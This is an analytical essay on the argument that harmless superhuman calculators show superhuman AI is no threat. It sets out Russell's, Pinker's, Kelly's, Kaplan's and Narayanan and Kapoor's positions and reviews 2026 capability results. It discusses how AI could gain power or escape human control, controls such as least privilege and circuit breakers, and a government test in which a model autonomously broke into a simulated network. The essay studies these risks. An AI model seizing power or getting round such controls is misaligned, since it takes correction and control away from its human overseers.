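# The calculator argument: superhuman calculators never took over, so why fear AI?

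## What the argument says and where it comes from

The calculator argument is a case against fearing advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Its usual wording comes from an opponent, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the leading textbook on AI. In chapter 6 of *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers on keeping control of machines more capable than people, Russell quotes the argument that electronic calculators "are superhuman at arithmetic" but did not take over the world, and "therefore, there is no reason to worry about superhuman AI."

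"Superhuman" means better than any human at a stated task. A calculator is superhuman at long division but cannot read a sentence. Calculators and chess programs are narrow systems, meaning that each performs one kind of task. Generality is the ability to perform well across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. At about thirteen, Russell wanted to make his Sinclair Cambridge Programmable calculator intelligent, but its programs could be at most thirty-six keystrokes long.

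A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds humans at thinking and decision making in "virtually all domains of interest," in the words of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the detailed case for taking such machines seriously as a danger. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) contrasts this with a "savant", software that greatly exceeds humans in only one or a few domains, and gives the pocket calculator as an example. In its hypothetical chart of 20 domains, the savant is ahead of humans in two and the superintelligence in 17.

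An objective is the outcome or score that people build, train or tell a machine to achieve. An agent is a system that chooses a series of actions in the world to achieve an objective. Software that compares flights, picks one and pays for it is a simple agent. A calculator is not an agent, because it only returns a number when someone presses the keys. Russell considers a machine intelligent to the extent that one can expect its actions to achieve its objectives.

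### Who said it

The remark is the first of five that Russell lists under the title "Instantly regrettable remarks". He explains that a perceived threat to a lifelong vocation can lead thoughtful people to say things they might later wish to retract, so he identifies the speakers only as well-known AI researchers. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, his October 2019 adaptation of the chapter for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, describes the remarks as a small sample from dozens he had come across in articles and at conferences. He gives no date, venue or reference in either place. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, reprinted all five in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of objections to worrying about AI, and cited Russell for them.

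The wording therefore comes from Russell, who rejects the argument. He may have copied it from an article, condensed something longer and better, or heard it as a quip on a conference panel. Readers can't tell which from what he published, and that is a good reason to judge the reasoning rather than its unknown authors.

AI researchers have put their names to things that come close. In 2016 Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, offered some reassurance in a post that Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. Engineers were already good at building machines with superhuman intelligence in very narrow domains, LeCun wrote, and a $30 toy could beat its owner at chess; what they did not know how to build was a general intelligence. LeCun tagged the post as not really serious. (Muehlhauser took the joke to cover only its closing proposal, which was to build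 a narrow AI whose sole purpose would be to destroy any malevolent general one.)

Alan Bundy of the University of Edinburgh made a serious case in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017). He pointed out that celebrated systems such as the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo were each useless outside their own specialty. Deep Blue, for example, could not move the pieces on a physical board. Bundy does not mention calculators, but Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, wrote on his site The Technium that "Your calculator is a genius in math". Kelly uses the calculator as an example of a machine that exceeds humans along one of many dimensions of intelligence. Neither LeCun's post nor Bundy's essay contains the bare inference from harmless calculators to harmless superhuman AI, so neither man is a good candidate for its author.

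### Russell's answers

Russell answers the calculator remark in one sentence, saying that "intelligence is not the same as arithmetic" and that a calculator's ability at arithmetic does not equip it to take over the world. He gives his refutations but calls them "quite unnecessary". The *Spectrum* adaptation prints three of the five remarks without the refutations and describes them as arguments that "hardly merit refutation." His slides for a 2021 Berkeley lecture, *The Future of AI*, list all five, again without replies. Yampolskiy confirms that the book answers each remark, and he, too, thinks the answers are unnecessary.

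Russell's sentence about arithmetic identifies the gap in the argument but doesn't explain what would equip a machine to take over the world, which a reader persuaded by the calculator comparison will want to know. His fuller reasoning, which is based on generality and objectives, appears elsewhere in the chapter, in his replies to Kelly and to people who assume that badly designed machines will stay under control. He discussed the subject again with the psychologist Steven Pinker on a Future of Life Institute podcast.

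The most similar argument on the list is about horses. It says that horses have superhuman strength and nobody worries about proving they are safe, so nobody need worry about proving that AI systems are safe either. Russell replies much as before that intelligence is not physical strength, and that strength does not equip a horse to take over the world. Both arguments are deflationary analogies, which compare AI with something familiar and harmless to show that the fear is misplaced. The horse version also raises the question of whether anyone should demand *proof* of safety. Yampolskiy uses an animal to argue the opposite way. Showing that a particular pit bull is safe to everyone is impractical, he writes, and the task looks harder still for a much more capable agent. People live alongside horses without any such proof, presumably because a bad horse can do only limited damage.

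Another remark is that machines have never killed millions of humans, "so, by induction, it cannot happen in the future." Russell replies that there is a first time for everything, and that before the first time the count is always zero. His reply refutes the claim that disaster cannot happen, but not the milder claim that a long clean record makes it less likely. A careful defender of the calculator comparison would make the milder claim instead.

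Another argument is that no physical quantity can be infinite, including intelligence, so concerns about superintelligence are overblown. Russell replies that a superintelligence need not be infinite to cause trouble, and that physics allows computing devices billions of times more powerful than the human brain. A limit on intelligence would be reassuring only if it were near the human level. Yampolskiy similarly argues that the supposed limits on self-improving machines don't help if they lie above human capabilities.

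The last remark compares superintelligent AI to a black hole appearing in near-Earth orbit, an event that would end the species but is so unlikely that nobody worries about it. Russell asks whether people wouldn't want to question the physicists about safety if most of the world's physicists were working to make one. I think this is his strongest reply, since black holes near Earth are unlikely partly because nobody is trying to make them, while AI researchers are trying to make superhuman AI.

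Reviewers did not defend the arguments on Russell's list. Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), described it as a collection of what Russell considers the stupidest arguments. Dihal (2020), in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, complained that too many people write about superintelligence instead of more pressing problems such as algorithmic injustice, but still called the argument about calculators and horses "an easy one". Russell picked these remarks for their weakness, so refuting them is little evidence of how he would fare against the best skeptical case.

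### The reasoning, step by step

Written out, with the unstated step put in, the argument runs:

1. Calculators are superhuman at arithmetic.
2. Calculators have not taken over the world.
3. So at least one machine that is superhuman at some task has not taken over the world.
4. So there is no reason to worry that superhuman AI will take over the world.

The premises about calculators are true, and the modest conclusion about "at least one machine" follows from them. Let S(x, t) mean that machine x is superhuman at task t, let T(x) mean that x takes over the world, and let c be a calculator. Then S(c, arithmetic) and not-T(c) imply that, for some machine x and task t, S(x, t) is true and T(x) is false.

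The final conclusion needs a much stronger premise, something like the claim that for *every* x, if S(x, t) holds for *nearly every* t, then T(x) is false. One harmless machine cannot establish a claim about all of them. The same reasoning would imply that there is no reason to worry about mushrooms because button mushrooms have never poisoned anyone.

The word "superhuman" also changes meaning between the premise and the conclusion. It first covers only arithmetic, but then has to cover nearly all tasks, since that is the kind of machine people worry about. The mathematician I. J. Good, whose 1965 paper Russell quotes, imagined a machine that could far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses "superhuman AI" for systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human, without limiting the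 term to a single task. Loose definitions make the change in meaning easy to miss. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* observes that if superintelligence just means exceeding human intelligence, a basic calculator already qualifies.

Fixing one of these faults does not fix the other. If every narrow system ever built turned out to be harmless, the generalization from one machine to all machines of its kind would hold, but the argument still wouldn't show what a machine with broad abilities might do. If "superhuman" keeps its one-task meaning throughout, the conclusion covers only machines like calculators and doesn't address the fear of more general AI.

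A defender could add a premise: whatever keeps calculators harmless will also keep far more general machines harmless. With that premise in place the argument would go through. But the added premise is the very thing in dispute, and no fact about calculators can supply it. (Piling up further examples of harmless superhuman machines gives an inductive argument, which is stronger and needs its own treatment.)

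The calculator refutes the claim that superhuman skill at anything at all is enough to make a machine dangerous, but it is hard to find anyone prominent who holds that claim. Bostrom worries about AI while accepting that calculators are superhuman. In a passage that *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes, he writes that "calculators outperform us in arithmetic" and lists them with bats, which interpret sonar better than people do, as examples of superhuman performance in narrow domains. Grace sets out the usual case for existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future, in order to criticize it, and that case begins with the claim that superhuman systems are likely to be goal-directed. Russell, in his *Spectrum* article, attributes the danger to machines that pursue a fixed objective which people have specified badly.

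The person Bundy complains about comes closest to holding the view the calculator argument attacks. This person sees a program beat every human at Go and concludes that it must be pretty smart in other ways too. The calculator is a useful corrective, because nobody supposes that a device could run an accounting firm just because it multiplies faster than any accountant. Bostrom and Russell, however, ask what would happen if engineers built a machine with broad ability. They do not infer that ability from a single feat.

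## The case that superhuman machines are harmless tools

A better defense of the calculator argument explains why calculators are harmless and argues that the same reason applies to far more capable machines. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, argues this way in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), his book on human progress. In the version that ran in Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*, he compares fearing an AI takeover to worrying that jet planes, which have surpassed eagles at flying, will someday "swoop out of the sky and seize our cattle."

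Pinker thinks that people who fear superhuman AI overlook the fact that making a machine more capable doesn't give it motives. A jet is faster than any eagle, but it never gets hungry and hunts as an eagle does, and a bigger engine wouldn't change that. He also thinks they overestimate how much intelligence can accomplish.

### Pinker's two fallacies

Pinker calls the first fallacy "a confusion of intelligence with motivation." He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." People dominate rivals and amass resources because natural selection, a competitive process, happened to combine reasoning with ambition in one species of primate. Engineers don't have to reproduce that combination. Pinker writes that a designed system could just as easily think like the shmoos in Al Capp's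 comic strip *Li'l Abner*, who use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

The second fallacy is to treat intelligence as "a miraculous elixir" that can solve any problem. Pinker describes it instead as "a contraption of gadgets," each equipped with knowledge about some domain. People and machines get such knowledge by testing explanations against reality, one domain at a time, and a faster processor does not make real-world events happen faster. In an example Pinker borrows from the computer scientist Ramez Naam, an AI might design a better chip in an instant, but somebody would still have to manufacture it in a plant that needs enormous amounts of energy, imported materials and specialized equipment. Pinker concludes that even a power-hungry AI would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation.

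Surprisingly, Bostrom agrees with him about motivation. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which Russell endorses, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The thesis allows for shmoos, and for much nastier things. So both sides agree that intelligence doesn't bring a lust for power with it, but they disagree about whether a machine with an innocent objective would do harm in pursuing it.

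The need for chip plants and power stations limits what a machine could do alone, but this is a weaker safeguard than it looks because people already build both for AI companies, willingly and for money. A machine's need for human cooperation protects people only if they would notice when to stop cooperating.

### Many dimensions of intelligence

Kevin Kelly argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on The Technium, that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept." He compares the calculator to the squirrel, which can remember where it put several thousand acorns, though nobody concludes from this that squirrels are smarter than people. *Wired* published the same text on April 25, 2017, under the heading *The AI Cargo Cult*.

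Suppose a mind's abilities form a list of scores, one for each kind of thinking. Mind A outranks mind B only if A scores at least as high on every item and higher on at least one. A calculator scores higher than its owner on arithmetic and lower on nearly everything else, so neither outranks the other. Kelly expects this to hold for every future machine, because engineers can't optimize every ability at once, and a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist would. He points out that physical machines as a class beat people at lifting, running and cutting, but after 200 years of industry no single machine beats an average person at everything.

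If Kelly is right, no machine outranks humanity, but a machine could harm people without outranking them. One that was bad at poetry but far better than people at breaking into computers would be dangerous enough. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably beat people at short-term memory, yet survive only because people let them. Kelly is more careful than some who cite him. He says the assumptions behind an AI takeover "might be true in the future" but lack evidence so far, and he expects some combined systems to exceed people in many dimensions.

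The trade-off argument now has a scholarly version. Pinker wrote in 2018 that he knew of no project to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. That is long out of date. In February 2026, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues complained in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that AGI had become the field's guiding goal. Yann LeCun is one of the four authors. They argue that people only seem general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good by human standards, but it is now fairly easy to write a program that beats him. Since energy and computing power are finite, a system that devotes all its resources to one task should beat a system that spreads the same resources over many. Their main example is AlphaFold, a program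 that predicts the shapes of proteins.

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, objected that brains are "extremely general," because in principle they can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and real people handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

None of this offers much reassurance about safety, which is not the paper's subject. In place of AGI, the paper recommends aiming for a system that can adapt to exceed humans "at any task humans can do," measured by how fast it learns new skills. Such a system would stop being a specialist once someone gave it another task to learn.

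### A machine that waits for input

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on the social and economic impact of AI at Stanford, responded in July 2026 to a call for an international treaty to ban superintelligence. In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, he writes that computers have no goals apart from what people instruct them to do, and that a superintelligent AI would just "sit there waiting for some input from us."

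Kaplan grants that it is "entirely feasible" for AI systems to improve themselves step by step. But he thinks they would only get better at the goals people had set, and that the improvement would eventually stop. A programmer can make a browser ten times faster, and then ten times faster again, but it will never fetch a page before the user asks for it. Kaplan still wants regulation, because he thinks people can do terrible things with AI.

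He also attributes computers' victories at chess and Go, and their success at protein folding, mainly to their ability to explore a huge range of possibilities quickly and systematically. Calculators can be described the same way, and perhaps an AI with vastly more speed and memory would be better equipped than people without being more intelligent. That may well be the right way to use the word "intelligent," but it matters less for safety, since a very well equipped machine with a mistaken instruction and control of a power grid could do damage before any operator noticed.

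A chatbot does wait for input between questions. In his own article, however, Kaplan looks forward to AI that will soon be "driving our cars, flying our planes" and allocating scarce resources. Systems with those jobs act for hours or months on a single instruction, choosing many steps that nobody specified. Russell worries about how such systems act once they have an instruction, even if they sit idle until then.

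### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, offer the version of the reassuring view that concedes the most and is therefore the hardest to refute. They set it out in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Thompson (2026) still used it as a starting point a year later in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. They use "normal" to put AI in a class with electricity and the internet, not to call it minor.

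Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and their case doesn't depend on machines staying narrow or lacking goals. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They describe the feared catastrophe as a sequence in which AI grows more capable, that capability turns into power, and people lose control. People who fear superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can stop capability from turning into power, so they try to make sure that a powerful AI will have the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead withhold that power from AI.

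Most of their proposed safeguards come from ordinary engineering. Auditors can test a system before its release and at intervals afterwards. Circuit breakers can halt it when it crosses a safety threshold. Under the security principle of "least privilege," a system gets access only to what its task requires. They also expect organizations to give machines more responsibility slowly. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible shoplifts them, its owners will stop using it long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades of such trials, while the game program AlphaZero, which could practice against itself at no risk to anyone, needed only hours.

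Narayanan and Kapoor think chess gives people the wrong intuition. Machines easily beat humans at chess because speed matters so much, and the two researchers expect few real-world tasks to be like that. Where superhuman speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers already build tightly limited automatic tools and keep people in charge of the whole system. Narayanan and Kapoor also make the testable predictions that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

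This argument depends on institutions withholding power from AI, and the essay contains evidence on both sides. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had the most cautious reputation and came out ahead, while Uber had to sell its unit. Social media companies neglected safety, and regulators were slow to act, partly because it is hard to trace a harm to a recommendation algorithm. Narayanan and Kapoor say that some uses of AI will resemble transport and others social media. They also leave out military AI, which is a large omission in a case for human control.

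Pinker also appeals to institutions. In a later essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he observes that advanced societies have long been able to put a government camera in every bar and bedroom, and he credits norms and laws with keeping democracies from doing it. This is a good example of people declining to use a technology, but it doesn't address technology that could act to get itself used.

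In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that controlling AI without first giving it the right values "doesn't even seem particularly hard." They acknowledge in a footnote that "our whole thesis might be wrong," and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same. Kaplan, who is on their side, thinks at least a modest form of recursive self-improvement is feasible.

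### Counting the harmless cases

Calculators surpassed people long ago, and chess engines, Go programs and AlphaFold have since done the same. None of these systems has sought power. Pinker notes that none of the AI programs of the 2010s had made a move toward taking over the lab. In chess, Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, puts today's best engines above 3600 on the Elo rating scale, against a human record of 2882. By the standard Elo formula, a player 718 points behind should expect about 1.6 points from 100 games. Stafford also reports that more people play chess than ever.

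Laplace's rule of succession turns a record like this into a number. Let p be the unknown chance that a superhuman system turns out harmless, and treat every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. After n harmless systems out of n, the probability density for p is (n + 1)pⁿ. The average value of p under that density is the chance that the next system is harmless:

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

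Twenty harmless systems out of 20 give 21/22, or about 95%. The remaining 1/22 is the chance of harm, a little under 5%.

That risk is large enough to matter when the harm is the loss of human control over the future. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that in early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The astronomers took more measurements, which settled the matter. The risk also adds up over many systems. By the same rule, the chance that the next 20 systems are *all* harmless is only 21/41, or about 51%.

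A defender can fairly object that, with no cases at all, the rule gives a 50% chance of harm, which nobody would have believed of the first calculator. Somebody who began 99% confident in safety, and held that view as firmly as if it rested on 100 earlier cases, would end at 119/120, or about 99.2%. The result also depends on what counts as a case. If every calculator ever sold is a separate case, n runs into the millions and the calculated risk is close to zero. If calculators, chess engines, Go programs and protein folders are one case each, n is 4 and the chance of harm is 1/6. None of these figures is an estimate of the danger from AI.

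More seriously, the rule works only if the next system resembles the earlier ones, like another ball drawn from the same urn. The hypothesis that all superhuman machines are harmless predicts a perfect record for calculators and chess engines. So does the hypothesis that narrow ones are harmless but general ones may not be. That record therefore cannot favor either hypothesis, however long it gets. Telling them apart would require examples of machines that are both superhuman and general.

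### What each analogy holds fixed

Calculators and jet planes have neither broad abilities nor objectives of their own. Either lack might explain why they are harmless, and these examples can't show which one does. AlphaFold is much the same. It predicts a protein's shape, and a biologist decides what to do with the prediction.

Unlike a calculator, a chess engine has an objective. It picks a long series of moves to beat an opponent who is trying to stop it, and it will give up its queen if that helps. But it can only make chess moves, and no chess move can prevent someone from unplugging the computer, or even refer to it. So the chess engine is evidence that a machine can pursue an objective with superhuman skill and do no harm, provided that its actions stay inside a game. Pinker and Kaplan need this to be true of machines that act outside games as well.

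### Overpopulation on Mars

People often group another remark with these analogies, though its logic is different. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, told a San Francisco conference in March 2016, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars," as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. In his written answer to *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, Ng added, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!"

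Ng's claim is about timing. In Splinter's interview *The case against killer robots*, he allowed that overpopulation might be a serious problem on Mars hundreds of years from now, and that some AI might "turn evil" hundreds or thousands of years from now, but he didn't see how to work productively on either problem yet. Pinker's argument about motivation, if correct, holds at any date, whereas Ng's will stop applying as machines improve.

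Russell replies that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on it. He also objects that people are already working hard to build more capable AI. He suggests this is like planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

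Ng judged the distance partly by machine translation. He told Splinter that programs had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world and still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor, who are not AI boosters, wrote that large language models had made it "relatively trivial" to build a translation application.

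## Whether superhuman skill stays narrow

Calculators and chess engines are harmless at least partly because they can do so little. The calculator argument therefore depends a good deal on whether engineers can get from a machine that is superhuman at one thing to one that is superhuman at many. In the debate transcribed in Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), Russell explained how he thinks they could.

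### From the Go board to the real world

Russell starts with Go, a board game in which players take turns placing stones to surround territory. Programs already make better decisions in Go than any person. He says the game is easy for a machine because the program can see the whole board and has all the rules, there are a couple of hundred legal moves to choose from, and a game lasts a couple of hundred moves. Russell asks what happens if engineers relax these restrictions and keep the decisions superhuman.

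A machine that can't see the whole board has to work out hidden facts from evidence it collects over time. Engineers call this state estimation, and Russell says it is quite difficult. StarCraft, a war game he includes among the machines' victories, already requires it, because players can't see most of what an opponent is doing. A machine that doesn't know the rules has to learn how its surroundings work while acting in them. DeepMind's program MuZero did this on a small scale when it learned chess and Go without being given the rules.

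The number of choices increases even more. Russell counts about 600 muscles in the human body and supposes that each could act about ten times a second, though the brain probably couldn't control them that fast. That makes 6,000 choices a second, or about 190 billion a year. At that rate, a plan passes a trillion choices after a little more than five years, and people's plans for careers and children last much longer.

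The possible combinations grow even faster. With 200 options at each of 200 moves, Go allows about 200²⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁶⁰, sequences of play. If each muscle can only contract or not, a body has 2⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁸⁰⁶, possible sequences of muscle movements in one second.

No machine could search through that many, and people don't try. Someone who wants to become a doctor chooses a medical school and then a term's classes, without planning the muscle movements. A machine would have to plan in large steps too. The muscle count probably overstates the difficulty for software, since a program can send an email or move money with one command. Hidden facts and unknown rules are harder to overcome.

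Russell expects progress because of how AI researchers work. After solving Go, they look for methods that handle the whole class of problems instead of moving on to "suicide Go" or chess with three queens. Then they try to relax the assumptions behind those methods. If they managed to relax all of them, he says, a general fighting an AI-directed army might find that the machine had anticipated every plan, and so might a chief executive competing with an AI-run company. Russell calls this conceivable but doesn't call it plausible.

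A calculator has no such path to wider competence. It follows a fixed procedure for each operation, without assessing a situation or comparing options. Relaxing its restrictions, by adding digits or functions, only produces a better calculator. A Go program looks ahead through possible moves and learns from the results of earlier games, and those methods can work on any problem that consists of a series of choices with a result at the end. Go programs are therefore a better precedent for advanced AI than calculators are.

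### Chimpanzees, generals and gadgets

Russell's argument assumes that one mind can be more capable than another overall, which Kevin Kelly denies. Russell answers that chimpanzees live at people's mercy despite having better short-term memory. In the debate, he said that a chimpanzee that has learned what digits are can easily memorize a 20-digit telephone number, and that people can't. Russell writes that a machine might one day beat people on every relevant dimension of intelligence, but his reply to Kelly doesn't depend on that.

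The example also suggests that some abilities matter far more than others. People control the chimpanzees' forests because they can plan, talk and work together in large numbers, and remembering digits doesn't make up for lacking those skills.

Pinker answered that the chimpanzee comparison assumes smarter systems will compete with us, as does Russell's comparison with American generals who outpaced the Iraqi army in the first Gulf War. That is a fair objection to the inference that capable systems will be dangerous. It doesn't affect the claim about breadth, since people are more broadly capable than chimpanzees whether or not the two species compete.

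Pinker objects to the idea of broad superhuman skill because he thinks knowledge comes one domain at a time. He doesn't think intelligence is a single power that a squirrel has a little of and a human has more of, so he sees no sense in imagining "even more of that." Russell had said that nobody could fully test a superintelligent machine, because the tester would have to simulate the entire world. Pinker replied that the world's complexity, including people's unpredictable reactions, would stop the machine from becoming superintelligent in the first place.

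This is a good argument against the idea of a machine that foresees everything, and Russell agreed that predicting someone's life a hundred years ahead is nonsense. But human generals and executives face the same complexity, and a machine would only have to cope with it better than they do.

A machine with a thousand skills is broad even if it learned each one separately, and a company can train a single model on medicine, then law, then programming. If Pinker is right, though, such a machine should do badly at tasks nobody prepared it for, which researchers can test.

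### Two forecasts

In 2018 Pinker called each AI system "an idiot savant" with little ability to handle problems it was not set up to solve. He gave good examples in Popular Science. A photo-captioning program had labeled an impending plane crash as an airplane parked on the tarmac, and game-playing programs could not handle slight changes in the scoring rules. He also said he knew of no project to build general AI, but that was soon outdated because OpenAI published a charter for building it that April.

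Two years later, despite their disagreement, Russell and Pinker both doubted that deep learning, which trains large networks of simple computing units on examples, could produce general intelligence by itself. Russell said the field would "hit a wall" unless it brought back older ideas about reasoning and knowledge. A deep learning system, he said, couldn't read a book and then use what it had learned to design a radio telescope. Pinker thought the field had partly hit the wall already, since a person who asked a phone for fast food restaurants other than McDonald's got a list of nearby McDonald's. Russell thought superintelligence needed major breakthroughs and would probably arrive by the end of the century, which he believed was later than most experts expected.

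Pinker's description fit the systems of 2018 but not those of 2026. Russell's predicted date is still decades away, so nobody can judge it yet, but his caution about deep learning now looks excessive.

### One model in unrelated fields

ARC-AGI-3, a test that the nonprofit ARC Prize launched in March 2026, measures something close to what Pinker said machines couldn't do. It places a model in small turn-based game worlds that it hasn't seen before and gives it no instructions. The model has to explore, work out the rules, infer what counts as winning and plan how to win. This removes or weakens two of the restrictions that Russell listed for Go, and the model doesn't even start with an objective. People can solve all of the games, but the leading AI models scored under 1% at launch.

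By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. This harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. A second harness, which also preserves the model's internal reasoning between turns, raised the score to 99.9%. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% with the standard harness. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that it reached 100% with the second harness. Since preserving the model's working memory raises the score so much, most of the remaining failures on the standard harness probably come from lost memory rather than an inability to understand new games.

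A high score on one test demonstrates only one skill. Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's own contest for ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, but that isn't evidence that its entry could run a business. Strong results from one model in unrelated fields are better evidence of breadth. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. The model ran with its safeguards off and faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave it some extra access at the start. Even so, breaking into a computer network has little in common with exploring an unfamiliar puzzle world, and a chess engine can do neither.

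ARC Prize also observed that Astra solved the games by writing down the mechanics as logical rules and making up its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. Pinker had argued since the 1980s that neural networks would need symbols of this sort, and one of his collaborators then was the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result "*extraordinarily* vindicating", but complains that outsiders know little about how the system works. They therefore can't tell whether Astra got past the supposed wall because OpenAI made the kind of breakthrough that Russell called for or because of more training of the usual sort.

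### Uneven skill

A model with broad abilities can still be better at some tasks than others. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls today's leading models "jagged" because they match experts on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple.

A team at Google tested models on simple questions. For *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 prompts in groups of four, each made up of a question and close variants of it. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When the researchers required a model to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%, according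 to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. That model taught itself unfamiliar games, but it still doesn't answer simple questions reliably.

The fall from about 97% to about 86% is less serious than it looks. A model that slips at random on 3% of questions will get four in a row right only 0.97⁴, or about 89%, of the time. The team also kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had failed at least once, so the exam identifies where models slip but doesn't measure how often they slip in ordinary use. Each of the top five models could solve every group of questions on some tries, but not consistently.

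Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. The plane-crash caption that Pinker made fun of in 2018 showed the same kind of weakness, though models now make such mistakes far less often.

Skill is uneven within a single occupation too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much of the company's own research its coding agents can do. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the agents' estimated success rate without human help was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

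| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warns that some of the rise may come from its researchers choosing tasks that suit the agents better. Still, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the agents.

Kevin Kelly could reasonably cite all this in support of his claim that minds have many dimensions. It gives much less support to his expectation of trade-offs, in which a machine gains in one ability by losing in others. Performance improved on the longer research tasks as well as the shorter ones, and GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score on the easy exam and strong results on the hard tests. Uneven ability is also poor protection, because somebody who wants to misuse a model, or a model working toward a bad objective, can rely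 on what the model does well.

### Newport's objection

None of this shows that language models will become superintelligent, and Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, argues that they won't. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he writes that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible, and that making language models larger "won't be nearly enough." He thinks many key innovations are missing. AI companies reply that their models will find those innovations by programming better versions of themselves, but Newport dismisses this as an idea that futurists have been promoting since the 1960s. He also points out that the systems that beat people at games and predict the shapes of proteins draw very little on language models.

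Newport may be right that larger models alone won't be enough. But he asserts this in his post without arguing for it, and people made similar predictions about deep learning before it produced the current models. His point about games and proteins supports Russell's position as much as his own. If researchers have several productive methods, they can combine them, and a limit on one won't necessarily stop the field.

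His complaint about self-improvement is stronger, because finishing a four-hour task set by a researcher falls far short of thinking of a new approach to AI. But self-improvement is no longer only speculation by futurists. OpenAI's agents complete a measurable share of its research tasks, and anyone can track whether that share keeps growing and whether the tasks get longer.

### What would settle the dispute

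Marcus doesn't accept success on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of general intelligence. He expects models to do best where a computer can verify the answer and to have "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". The evidence so far can't rule this out. A game records a win, and a tester can see whether a model got into a network, but there are few such signals to show whether a merger was wise or a treatment plan was right for a patient.

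A fair test would give one finished model work from many occupations, and people outside the company would choose that work after training had ended. Some of the jobs should last for months, with hidden information and no automatic scoring, and the model should have to succeed repeatedly. If it matched good professionals in most of the occupations, it would be hard to keep saying that superhuman skill stays narrow. If it did well only where a computer could check the result, or needed fresh training for every new job, Pinker's picture of separate gadgets would be much more convincing. OpenAI defines general AI in terms of economic work, but EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that the company had published no score for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of such work.

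Testing Newport's claim requires checking instead whether AI systems come up with methods that researchers did not ask for but recognize as major advances. Giving each new model the same set of research tasks would also remove the doubt about what OpenAI's researchers choose to delegate.

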